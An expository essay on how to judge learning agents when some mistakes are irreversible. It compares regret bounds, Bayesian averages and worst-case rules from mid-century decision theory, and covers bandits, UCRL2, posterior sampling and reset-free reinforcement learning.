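# Judging agents when some mistakes are irreversible: regret guarantees versus averages over environments

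## The problem of irreversible mistakes and the terms it needs

An agent that does not know its surroundings learns about them mostly by acting in them. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies such agents, treats this as trial and error, in which the agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and adjusts. The agent learns from its mistakes, and in much of the theory it makes up for them over time. But some mistakes are irreversible. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives examples from surgery and spaceship control, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an essay on learning theory, adds death. When such mistakes are possible, no learning method is guaranteed to do nearly as well as an agent that knew its surroundings from the start. It is then unclear what counts as a good agent,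 and theorists have given several incompatible answers since the 1940s.

### Two buttons

In the smallest example, an agent faces two buttons, A and B. One sends it to Heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other sends it to Hell, where it receives 0 at every step. The buttons look alike, so the agent can learn which is which only by pressing one. If it presses neither within a minute, it goes to Hell.

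The example comes from Marcus Hutter, who founded the theory of universal artificial intelligence (the study of idealised agents meant to cope with any computable environment). It appears in section 5.3.2 of his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and Leike (2016) restates it from there in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Hutter had already used it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) against a bound he would have liked to prove. He wanted a single policy whose total reward, in every environment, falls short of the best possible total by an amount that becomes negligible as the run gets longer. The example shows, using only two buttons, that no such policy exists.

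An *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with, described by the probability of each observation and reward given the past and the agent's actions. In the panel example, the environment is either the A-world, where A leads to Heaven, or the B-world, where B does. A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next action, possibly at random, from the history so far.

Both worlds are *Markov decision processes* (MDPs), meaning that the agent can observe the current state, and the next state and reward depend only on that state and the agent's action. The three states are the room with the panel, Heaven, and Hell. In Heaven and Hell the agent keeps acting, but its actions have no effect. Other environments can have hidden states and effects that depend on the whole history, but the difficulty with the buttons arises even without these complications.

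A reward of 1 per step for ever adds up to infinity, so a comparison of policies needs either a cut-off after T steps or *discounting*. Under the usual geometric discount, a reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as a reward now, where γ is a number a little below 1. The *value* of a policy in an environment is its expected discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ to keep it between 0 and 1:

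value = (1 − γ) × expected (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is a time scale. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and about 99% of the total weight falls on the first 459 steps. Hutter (2007) remarks in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that every way of damping future rewards introduces a time scale, so no choice is neutral. As γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more patient, and "the long run" in this literature often means that limit. Heaven has value 1 and Hell has value 0 at every γ, so the difference between them doesn't depend on how patient the agent is.

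### Why no policy does well in both worlds

*Regret* is the value of the best policy for the true environment minus the value the agent gets. Kosoy uses the discounted version, which lies between 0 and 1. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses an undiscounted version, which is the highest expected total reward any policy could achieve over a given number of steps minus the agent's expected total over the same steps. Both versions give the same conclusion for the buttons.

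Under any policy, the agent sees the same things in the A-world and the B-world until it presses a button, so it presses A with the same probability p in both. (We can ignore the case where it presses neither button before the minute is up, since it then goes to Hell in both worlds, which only increases its regret.) In the A-world its value is p and the best policy's value is 1, so its regret is 1 − p. In the B-world its regret is p. The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Over T undiscounted steps, the total regrets are (1 − p)T and pT, and the larger is at least T/2.

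The proof doesn't depend on the agent's memory or computing power. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because it has no evidence to reason from. Leike gives the result for policies that press one button, where the regret over m steps is m in one world and 0 in the other. Choosing by coin toss halves the worst-case regret, but it still grows in proportion to time.

Theorists usually ask for *sublinear* regret, meaning total regret that grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. This demand can be easy to meet. If the panel is changed so that the agent presses a button at every step and gets 1 for the good one and 0 for the bad one, it can press A once, look at the reward, and stay with whichever button is good. Its total regret is then at most 1 however long it lives, or 1 − γ in discounted terms. The agent starts out just as ignorant as before,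 and the only difference is that a wrong press loses the reward for one step instead of for the whole future.

The repeatable panel is an example of a *learnable class*, a set of environments for which some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that goes to zero in every member of the set as γ approaches 1. (With a cut-off in place of a discount, regret per step goes to zero as T grows.) The definition uses a family rather than a single policy because an agent with a longer future can spend longer on careful tests. A fixed policy with a fixed chance of a fatal blunder, say 1%, loses around 1% of everything over any long stretch, whereas a family can let the chance shrink as the horizon grows. If the chance is 1/√T, the expected loss over T steps is at most about √T, which is negligible per step. This doesn't help with the original buttons, since the agent can't test anything before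 the press that counts.

Learnability is a property of a set of environments, not of a single environment. The set containing only the A-world is learnable, since the agent can always press A, and the set containing only the B-world is learnable in the same way. Any set that contains both is unlearnable. The set of all computable environments contains both, which is why Leike concludes that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable. By a proposition in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a countable set is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are, so infinite size alone doesn't make a countable set unlearnable. Every unlearnable countable set has a finite subset that is already unlearnable, like the pair of button worlds.

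Hutter doubted whether regret is a fair measure here. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he suggests counting wrong decisions along the history that the agent actually produced, so that pressing the wrong button counts as one error rather than m lost rewards. He thinks one should not blame somebody too much for a single wrong choice made with too little information. This seems right about blame, but it has an awkward consequence as a measure of performance. All actions in Hell are equally good, so an agent that lands there makes no further errors and from then on scores as well as an agent in Heaven.

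### Adding a prior

So far the agent has had no opinion about which world it is in. A *prior* supplies one: it is the probability the agent gives to each possible environment before it acts. Let q be the prior probability of the A-world. A policy that presses A with probability p then has an average value of

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This expression is linear in p, so pressing A maximises it if q is above 1/2, and pressing B maximises it if q is below 1/2. The policy with the highest average value over the prior is the *Bayes-optimal policy*. *Bayesian regret* is regret averaged over the prior. The best achievable value in each world does not depend on what the agent does, so a policy that maximises average value also minimises Bayesian regret. The smallest achievable Bayesian regret is min(q, 1 − q), the chance that the button a Bayes-optimal policy presses is the wrong one. It is 0.1 at q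 = 0.9 and 1/2 at q = 1/2, where every policy is Bayes-optimal.

In a learnable class, the choice between low average regret and low regret in every environment hardly matters in the long run. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* contains a theorem that if the class is countable and the prior gives every environment in it positive probability, the Bayesian regret of a family of policies goes to zero exactly when the family learns the class. Vanishing Bayesian regret implies learning because an environment with prior probability w contributes w times its regret to the average, so its regret is at most the Bayesian regret divided by w. It follows from the theorem that Bayes-optimal policies learn any learnable class.

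This link does not hold in the button example, where the agent's Bayesian regret is at least min(q, 1 − q), however patient it is. At q = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal policy has a Bayesian regret of only 0.1, but its regret in the B-world is 1, the maximum possible.

### What counts as a trap

Pressing the wrong button is the standard example of a *trap*. Defining a trap as any state with no way out is too broad, because it includes states that even the best policy reaches. For example, if the universe will end in heat death whatever anyone does, then heat death is inescapable, but ending up in it is not a mistake.

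Kosoy does call a state a trap, but only if reaching it forces regret to grow linearly. This condition adds the missing comparison with a better policy. Applying the word to actions is more convenient still, and her formal definitions, which cover MDPs with finitely many states and actions, make this possible. For each action in a given state, the highest value still attainable after it has a limit as γ approaches 1. The actions with the highest limit destroy no value in the long run, and every other action is a trap. In the A-world the limit is 1 for button A and 0 for button B, so B is a trap. In Hell every action has limit 0, so none is a trap. Because at least one action in each state has the highest limit, an agent never faces a choice in which every option is a trap.

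These values are expectations, so an action can be a trap without being certain to end badly. Suppose one lever always leads to Heaven, and another leads to Hell one time in a hundred and otherwise to Heaven. Pulling the second lever loses 0.01 of long-term value, so it is strictly speaking a trap, though a mild one. The definition also distinguishes randomness within an environment from uncertainty about which environment the agent is in. If a fair coin inside a single environment decided which button led to Heaven, neither button would be a trap.

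At a fixed γ, there is no sharp line between traps and other mistakes. Suppose an action gives the agent reward 0 for N steps, then 1 per step forever. The agent gets a fraction γᴺ of the value it could have achieved. With N = 100, it loses about 63% of that value at γ = 0.99, but only about 1% at γ = 0.9999. The loss goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so by the strict definition the action is not a trap for any finite N. Yet an agent whose horizon is about a hundred steps still loses most of the achievable value. For an agent with a given horizon, then, a trap is an action that permanently loses a *substantial* part of the achievable long-term value, and how much is substantial is a matter of degree.

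### Three standards for a good agent

On one view, an agent does well in front of the panel if it gets close to the best value achievable in its actual environment. Since nobody knows beforehand which environment that is, theorists who take this view usually try to prove a *frequentist guarantee*, a bound on performance that holds in every environment of some class, and then argue that the actual environment belongs to the class. If the class contains both the A-world and the B-world, no bound on regret can be below 1/2. Anyone who wants a better guarantee has to exclude at least one of them and justify the exclusion.

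Another answer is that a good agent is one whose policy has the highest average value across environments, weighted by the prior. By this standard, an agent that presses the button more likely to be the right one has acted well even if it lands in Hell. The best-known version is the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes it as discounted reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs.

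The remaining answer is to judge policies by their worst case, which can be done in two ways. *Maximin* means choosing the policy whose lowest value across the possible environments is highest. *Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. With these buttons, both rules lead to a fair coin toss, although a third button with a guaranteed value above 1/2 would beat the coin under either rule. The rules can lead to different choices when the best achievable value differs between environments, but here it is 1 in both.

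With a prior of q = 0.9 on the A-world, the figures are as follows.

| Policy | Regret in the A-world | Regret in the B-world | Largest regret | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Press B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the agent is in the B-world, a different choice is best under each standard. Pressing B does best in the actual environment, pressing A does best on average, and flipping the coin has the best worst case.

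## Averages, worst cases and regret in decision theory, 1945 to the 1960s

Averaging over a prior and guarding against the worst case are both older than reinforcement learning. Mid-century statisticians studied them in a simpler problem, in which a person makes one choice without knowing the "state of nature" (their term for the environment), collects a payoff, and stops. The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the worst-case standard in work published between 1945 and 1950. His school considered it meaningless to assign probabilities to states of nature, so he couldn't average over them and needed another rule. According to Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Wald never argued for his rule and said only that it might appeal to some people.

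### A risky action and a safe one

Suppose a risky action pays 1 in environment X and 0 in environment Y, while a safe action pays 0.4 in both. The agent chooses once and may randomise. If it takes the risky action with probability p, its expected payoff is 0.4 + 0.6p in X and 0.4(1 − p) in Y.

A maximin agent maximizes the lower of these numbers. For any p above zero, that is the payoff in Y, which falls as p rises, so the agent plays safe and secures 0.4. A Bayesian agent that gives X probability q expects q from the risky action and 0.4 from the safe one, so it takes the risk when q is above 0.4.

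Savage proposed applying the worst-case rule to regret instead of payoff. He called regret "loss" because the word "regret" seemed to him charged with emotion. The best action has a payoff of 1 in X and 0.4 in Y, so the agent's regret is 0.6(1 − p) in X and 0.4p in Y. As p increases, the first falls and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.6, where both are 0.24.

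| Policy | Payoff in X | Payoff in Y | Regret in X | Regret in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Take the risk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Take the risk with probability 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The highest Bayesian regret a Bayes-optimal agent can have is also 0.24. If the prior probability of X is q, the Bayesian regret is 0.4(1 − q) for taking the risk and 0.6q for playing safe. A Bayes-optimal agent gets the smaller of the two, which is largest at q = 0.4, where both are 0.24. This is called the *least favourable prior* because it gives the best policy its highest Bayesian regret.

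The match isn't a coincidence. At q = 0.4, a policy that takes the risk with probability p has Bayesian regret

0.4 × 0.6(1 − p) + 0.6 × 0.4p = 0.24,

whatever p is. A policy's largest regret can't be smaller than its average regret, so no policy can keep its largest regret below 0.24, and the 0.6 mixture attains that bound. Savage used the same kind of weighting to prove that a policy was the minimax-regret one. With finitely many actions and environments the two numbers always agree, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games. One player picks the policy, and an imaginary opponent picks the prior.

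Statisticians still use least favourable priors. Adusumilli (2026) studies decisions in which both the prior and the model that links data to states may be wrong. Errors in the model change the loss function, but doubt about the prior still requires a search for the least favourable one.

### Wald's complete class theorem

A policy is *admissible* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Wald's *complete class theorem* implies that, in the finite case with randomisation allowed, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved a more general version, in which for any procedure there is a Bayes-optimal procedure, for some prior, that does at least as well in every environment.

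For two environments, the proof can be drawn on a graph. Each policy is a point, with its payoff in X on the horizontal axis and its payoff in Y on the vertical axis. Because the agent can randomise, the points form a convex set, which in the example is the straight segment from (0.4, 0.4) to (1, 0). If a policy is admissible, no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in the other. A straight line that does not slope upward can then be drawn through the policy's point so that the whole set lies on or to one side of it. All points on this line have the same weighted sum of the two payoffs. When the weights are scaled to add up to 1, they form a prior, and no policy has a higher average payoff under that prior than the admissible one. In the example, the weights are 0.4 on X and 0.6 on Y, and every policy on the segment averages 0.4.

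The converse, that a Bayes-optimal policy is admissible, holds if the prior gives every state positive probability. Rougier asks students to prove this in *HW4, Theory of Inference 2015/6*, a University of Bristol course sheet. The proof is short, since a policy that did at least as well in every state and better in one would have a higher average. The converse can fail without this condition. For example, an agent that is certain of X is indifferent between the risky action and another that yields 1 in X and 0.3 in Y, although the second is plainly better.

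So if someone rejects priors and looks only at worst cases, but their policy is admissible, some Bayesian could have chosen the same policy. The maximin agent in the example acts like a Bayesian who gives X a probability of 0.4 or less. To that extent, the dispute between the rules is about priors. In the preface to his 1972 edition, Savage wrote that careful study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, and he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the older school.

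Minimax regret and Bayesian choice differ in more than the prior they use. A Bayesian keeps the same q from one problem to the next, while the prior implicit in minimax regret changes with the payoffs. If the safe action has payoff c, the least favourable probability of X is also c. If the safe payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the agent acts as if X had become much more likely, although it has learned nothing about X. The prior of 0.4 also doesn't explain the 0.6 mixture by itself, since a Bayesian with that prior is indifferent among all the policies.

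### Milnor's axioms

Another way to compare the rules is to ask which general principles each one obeys. The mathematician John Milnor did this systematically in *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), which circulated as a RAND memorandum before it was published in 1954. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz had already characterised a rule of his own, using axioms from a discussion paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff.

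Milnor's candidates included maximin, minimax regret, and the Laplace rule, which is to give every state the same probability and maximise the average. All three satisfy several of his axioms. Within any one set of options they give a complete and transitive ranking, the labels of actions and states make no difference, and an action that pays more in every state ranks higher. Three further axioms separate them:

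- *Row adjunction*: making a new action available doesn't change the ranking of the old ones.
- *Column linearity*: adding the same amount to every action's payoff in one state doesn't change the ranking.
- *Column duplication*: describing one state as two, with identical payoffs, doesn't change the ranking.

| Rule | Row adjunction | Column linearity | Column duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | yes | yes | no |
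| Maximin | yes | no | yes |
| Minimax regret | no | yes | yes |

Each rule fails exactly one of the three. With X and Y at probability 1/2 each, a Laplace agent takes the risk, because its expected value is 0.5 and playing safe is worth 0.4. If someone splits Y into "Y and raining" and "Y and dry", the probability of X drops to 1/3 and the agent plays safe.

Maximin fails column linearity. If the agent gets a bonus of 0.6 in Y whatever it does, the risky action yields 1 in X and 0.6 in Y, and the safe one yields 0.4 in X and 1 in Y. The bonus gives no reason to prefer either action, yet a maximin agent that used to play safe now takes the risk with probability 0.6. The bonus makes the best achievable payoff 1 in both environments, so maximin now chooses the same policy as minimax regret. Puppe and Schlag (2007), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*,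 use a step of this kind, which they take from Chernoff, to prove that minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies their version of its axioms.

Their paper also notes that Milnor's proofs assume the same payoffs are possible in every state. If every payoff in the very bad states is lower than every payoff in the good ones, a rule that ignores the very bad states can satisfy all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. The axioms lead to the familiar worst-case rule only if the ranges of payoffs overlap.

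Equal priors violate column duplication, so their rankings depend on a seemingly arbitrary division into states. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that the problem is much more general. If one action has payoffs (2, 1) in two states and another has (1, 2), they tie by symmetry. Splitting the second state turns them into (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which still tie if splitting makes no difference. A third action, (2, 2, 1), ties with (1, 2, 2) by symmetry and therefore with (2, 1, 1) by transitivity, even though it is better than (2, 1, 1) in one state and never worse. Anyone who wants to rank it higher must give up symmetry, transitivity, row adjunction (the condition that adding an action doesn't change how the others rank) or indifference to splitting, and Gustafsson thinks we should drop the last.

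### Savage's theorem and the choice of a prior

Savage argued for averaging on the grounds that a person with orderly preferences already has a prior. He started from preferences among *acts*, where an act assigns a consequence to every state, and imposed seven postulates. The first is that the person can rank all acts, and that the ranking is transitive. The second, the *sure-thing principle*, is that if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the person's preference between them doesn't depend on what those consequences are. Another is that the size of the prize doesn't affect which of two events the person would rather bet on. The rest are more technical, and one requires that the person can divide the states very finely.

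Savage's representation theorem shows that if a person's preferences satisfy these postulates, there is exactly one probability distribution over the states, and a utility function unique apart from its zero and unit, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Savage pointed out that Wald's school had to reject the first postulate because, together with the sure-thing principle, it leads to the probabilities they thought meaningless.

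The theorem derives a person's probabilities from their preferences, but it doesn't settle which prior to hold. One agent might take the risk whenever the safe payoff is below 0.9, and another only when it is below 0.1. Both can satisfy every postulate, the first with a prior of 0.9 on X and the second with a prior of 0.1. If they face the same environment, at least one of them is badly misinformed.

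Others doubted that a single prior could describe ignorance. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* traces this doubt to Daniel Ellsberg, who objected in 1961 that Savage's framework seems to leave no room for uncertainty distinct from risk. Later theorists built axioms for agents averse to ambiguity. Such an agent may hold a range of priors and maximise the lowest expected payoff across them. If it puts the probability of X somewhere between 0.25 and 1, it values the risky action at 0.25 and chooses the safe action.

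### Objections and replies

Maximin is usually criticized for ignoring how likely the worst case is. Savage thought this made the rule useless for statistics, because it can also lead an agent to ignore evidence. In his example, a person owns a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it loses 1 unit of utility in either case. Using it loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Suppose a free test gives the wrong verdict one time in a hundred. If the ladder is defective, a person who follows the test gets −1.09 on average, slightly worse than the certain −1 from replacing it, so a maximin agent replaces the ladder whatever the test shows. Following the test has a largest regret of only 0.09, compared with about 1.64 for the best policy without the test.

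A defender of maximin can reply that the agent already accounts for likelihood when it decides which environments to take seriously, and some theorists of learning agents have since taken this approach. Maximin also clearly makes sense when an adversary picks the environment.

The complaint also applies to minimax regret. Savage imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the regret rule, one should toss a fair coin to decide whether to take it, though he expected his readers to think that betting against obsolescence was a very sound investment. He defended the rule only for cases where the largest regret is small, in which a person who distrusts their own vague probabilities can reasonably settle for a guarantee. He thought such cases were common in practice because observations are often easy to obtain.

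Chernoff objected in 1954 that, under minimax regret, adding an option the agent doesn't choose can reverse its choice between two others. In the running example, an agent that can't randomise prefers the risky action, whose largest regret is 0.4, to the safe one, whose largest regret is 0.6. If a third action is available that pays 0 in X and 0.65 in Y, the best payoff in Y rises from 0.4 to 0.65. The largest regret of the risky action then becomes 0.65, while that of the safe action stays at 0.6 and that of the new action is 1, so the agent switches from risky to safe. If the agent can randomise, the probability that it takes the risky action falls from 0.6 to 0.35, and it still never uses the third action. Savage compared this to a customer who, on seeing that the butcher has geese, takes a duck instead of a chicken.

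*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) shows that no single preference order can represent such choices, as one can for maximin. There are several replies. Savage granted that it would be absurd to say the rule selects the best action, but he knew of nobody who said so, since people used it only as a rule of thumb. He also suggested reading minimax regret as a compromise within a group whose members hold different priors, and it isn't strange for a group to change its compromise when a new option arrives. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) replies more directly that the reversal never makes the agent choose a dominated option, so it is not a sound reason to dismiss the rule.

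The damage is also limited. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains that a new option can't change the choice among old ones if in every scenario some old option is at least as good. The third action above changes the choice only because it is the best in Y. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) still uses a weakened independence axiom of this kind. I find the reversal easier to accept in a compromise than in a single agent, whose reasons for preferring risky to safe haven't changed.

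The Bayesian's weak point is the prior. An agent that gives X a probability of 0.9 takes the risk, and if it is in Y, it loses 0.4 even though it followed its rule. The standard reply is that evidence corrects priors, because people who start with different opinions come to agree after enough shared observations, as long as none of them ruled out the truth at the start. This is a good reply when the observations arrive before the decision that matters.

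### When the choice is final

If the agent could choose again at every step, it would learn from one trial of the risky action what to do from then on, and its total regret would be at most 0.4. But if the first choice fixes the payoff at every later step, no policy can guarantee a regret below 0.24 per step.

A one-shot choice therefore already has the structure of a trap. The risky action permanently loses 0.4 per step in Y, but the safe action is a worse trap because it permanently loses 0.6 per step in X. The two-button problem replaces the safe action with one that yields 0 in X and 1 in Y, which raises the lowest worst-case regret from 0.24 to 0.5.

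## Regret bounds for learning agents and the assumption of recovery, 1985 to 2026

The *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines, is the standard model of choices that an agent can make again and again. In each round the agent pulls one of K arms and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has its own reward distribution, which never changes, so a bad pull wastes only that round. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and that no policy that learns in every bandit can do better in the long run.

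This is a frequentist guarantee, since it holds in each bandit separately and needs no prior. But the constant multiplying the logarithm grows as the best two arms get closer, so a bound that covers all bandits at once has to be weaker. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why. With K arms, after T rounds the agent has pulled some arm at most T/K times, so its estimate of that arm's average reward is off by roughly √(K/T). If one arm is better than the rest by only that much, the agent can't reliably find it and loses about √(K/T) per round, or √(KT) in total. With 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, the total is around 1,000, or 0.01 per round. Known algorithms match this rate up to logarithmic factors, so bandits are learnable.

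### The diameter

In an MDP, a bad action can reduce later rewards as well as the immediate one, because it can move the agent to a worse state. The size of this loss depends on how long the agent needs to get back. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the *diameter* D, which is the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. An MDP with a finite diameter is *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other.

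Suppose Heaven and Hell in the two-button example each had a door back to the room. Heaven's door always works, and Hell's opens with probability 1/N at each attempt. The longest journey is then from Hell to Heaven. It takes N steps on average to leave Hell and one more to press the right button, so D = N + 1. An agent that presses the wrong button first loses, on average, N rewards in Hell and one more on its second visit to the room, for a total of D.

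An agent that lives ten million steps loses little reward to a door with N = 1,000. If N is 100,000 and the agent lives only 10,000 steps, the wrong button is in effect a trap, because the agent has about a 90% chance of never getting out and loses about 95% of its reward on average.

### Optimism and UCRL2

Jaksch and colleagues proved their main guarantee for an algorithm called UCRL2. At the start it knows only which states and actions exist. It works in rounds of planning and acting:

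1. For every action in every state, the agent counts how often it has tried the action, what reward it got on average, and where it ended up.
2. It considers every MDP that fits these counts within a margin of error, which shrinks like one over the square root of the number of tries. With high probability the true MDP is among them.
3. It picks the plausible MDP in which an agent could earn the highest average reward, and works out the best policy for that MDP.
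4. It follows this policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. Then it goes back to the first step.

The rule behind this is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. If the optimistic MDP is close to the truth, the agent's policy is nearly optimal. Otherwise, the agent soon visits the places where its model is wrong and collects data that rule the model out. An agent without optimism might settle for a mediocre policy and never discover a better one.

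Regret here means T times the best achievable average reward, minus what the agent actually collects. For an MDP with S states and A actions, Jaksch and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

This grows roughly as √T, so the loss per step goes to zero. But the constants are large. With ten states, ten actions, D = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound stays above T, the most any agent can lose, for about the first 340 billion steps. Doubling D makes that period about four times as long.

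D enters the proof because it limits how much more reward one state can be worth than another. An agent in the worse state can reach the better one in D steps on average, missing at most D rewards on the way, so the difference is at most D. If the agent misestimates where an action leads, the reward it loses is therefore at most D times the size of the error. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, sharpened this by counting the reward the agent misses on the way instead of the steps, since an agent that moves slowly through high-reward states misses little.

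Some dependence on D is unavoidable. Jaksch and colleagues also show that for any algorithm there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which its expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), provided that S and A are at least 10, D isn't too small, and T is at least DSA. They build it from pairs of states, with a reward of 0 in one state of each pair and 1 in the other. Every action switches between the two with probability 4/D, except for one action in one pair, unknown to the agent, that is slightly more likely to move it from the state with reward 0 to the state with reward 1. When D is large the agent rarely moves, so it learns little from each trial of an action. UCRL2's upper bound is larger than this lower bound by a factor of about √(DS), a gap that a later algorithm closed up to logarithmic factors.

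As D goes to infinity, so does the upper bound, which then adds nothing to the fact that an agent can't lose more than T. The lower bound starts to apply at T = DSA, where it equals 0.015 · T, a fixed fraction of everything the agent could have earned. That point moves further into the future as D grows. In the panel example, the limit is a Hell whose door never opens, so the earlier argument applies, and regret in at least one of the two worlds stays at T/2 or more forever.

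A trap always makes the diameter infinite, but an MDP can have infinite diameter without containing a trap. Dai gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, which is irreversible but harmless. The theory requires the best achievable average reward to be the same from every state, and Dai calls an MDP with this property *recoverable*. Without it, an agent can unknowingly enter a part of the MDP where even the best policy earns less, and its regret then grows linearly.

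### Posterior sampling

An agent with a prior can instead explore by sampling from its posterior, which is the prior updated on everything it has seen. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) analysed one such method, PSRL, in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. PSRL divides time into episodes of a fixed length τ. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one MDP at random from its posterior and acts for the whole episode as if that MDP were the true one.

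The analysis uses the fact that, given what the agent knows at the start of an episode, the true MDP and the sampled one have the same probability distribution. The best achievable value is therefore the same in both on average, so the agent's expected regret equals the expected difference between what its policy would earn in the sampled MDP and what it earns in the true one. That difference shrinks as the agent gathers data about the states it visits. This gives a Bayesian regret of at most order τS√(AT log(SAT)) for any prior, where τ is the episode length. UCRL2's bound has D in place of τ.

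Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, also report that PSRL far outperforms UCRL2 in simulations. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, later proved that the unmodified method achieves, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible long-run regret rate for the least favourable prior. They still assume fixed-length episodes, each starting from a state that doesn't depend on what the agent did before.

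PSRL falls into traps if the environment doesn't reset between episodes. Osband and colleagues describe it as choosing each policy with the probability that it is optimal, so the agent eventually acts on every hypothesis it still considers possible, however unlikely. Suppose an agent has steady work with a reward of 0.9 per step and a lever it has never pulled, which leads to Heaven with probability 0.01 and otherwise to Hell. A Bayes-optimal agent keeps working, because pulling the lever is worth only 0.01 per step on average. A PSRL agent has a 1% chance in each episode of sampling the hypothesis that the lever leads to Heaven, in which case it pulls the lever. Otherwise it keeps working and learns nothing about the lever, so the probability stays at 0.01. The chance that it has pulled the lever is 63% after 100 episodes, and it is certain to do so eventually.

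The Bayes-optimal agent's Bayesian regret is 0.001 per step, while the PSRL agent's is 0.891 in the long run. If the world restarted after every episode, the PSRL agent would lose at most one episode's reward and never pull the lever again. An optimistic agent such as UCRL2 is no safer. It treats an untried action as leading to the best outcome consistent with the data, so it would pull the lever almost at once.

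Osband and colleagues say that PSRL is neither Bayes-optimal nor an approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy, so this isn't a flaw in the proof. Sampling takes less computation than working out how much each experiment is worth, and it's a good substitute as long as no experiment can do too much harm.

Some versions of posterior sampling don't need resets, but their guarantees assume a limit on how much the starting state can matter, and this limit must hold in every MDP the prior allows. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, use a simple example to argue that under most continuous priors, including common uninformative ones, there is very likely no such limit.

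### Restarting the world

The simplest way to rule out traps is to assume that learning happens in episodes. If the state returns to a starting point every H steps, a mistake can lose at most H steps of reward. This assumption is natural for board games and simulators, which are easy to restart, but resetting a robot usually requires a person to pick it up and put it back.

One can also leave resets in the model and penalize them. Dai adds a reset action that returns the agent to its initial state and gives no reward, then judges an algorithm by both its regret and how often it resets. Dai's modified UCRL2 is given the exact effect of a reset, so it does not need to try resets to learn what they do. In a small test, it collected more reward than the unmodified versions and reset less often.

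Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, went further and proved that an agent can keep both its regret and its number of resets sublinear. In their setting, each episode starts where the last one ended, unless the agent got into a state that required a reset. They have to assume that at the start of every episode some policy avoids further resets. To show that assuming this only for the first episode isn't enough, they describe a case where an early mistake forces a reset that puts the agent in a trap, a state from which every action leads to another reset. The agent can't know beforehand which actions to avoid, so with constant probability it ends up needing resets forever.

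### States that the agent can't reach

The diameter can be infinite simply because the list of states includes some that the agent can never reach. Fruit and colleagues use a standard taxi simulation as an example. Its 500 states are all the combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination, but the agent can never reach 100 of them. UCRL2 treats each unseen state as if it gave the maximum reward and had a small chance of being reached, so it never stops trying to reach them. In the experiments its regret grew linearly, although nothing in the taxi simulation is dangerous.

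Their algorithm, TUCRL, stops trying to reach such states after a while. In an MDP with S states and A actions, if the agent has tried an action more than about √(t/SA) times by step t without reaching a new state, it treats that action as unable to lead to one. With ten states, ten actions and a million steps, the threshold is 100 tries. The threshold rises with time, so the agent occasionally reconsiders. Its regret over T steps is of order √T and depends on the diameter of only the part of the MDP the agent can move around in.

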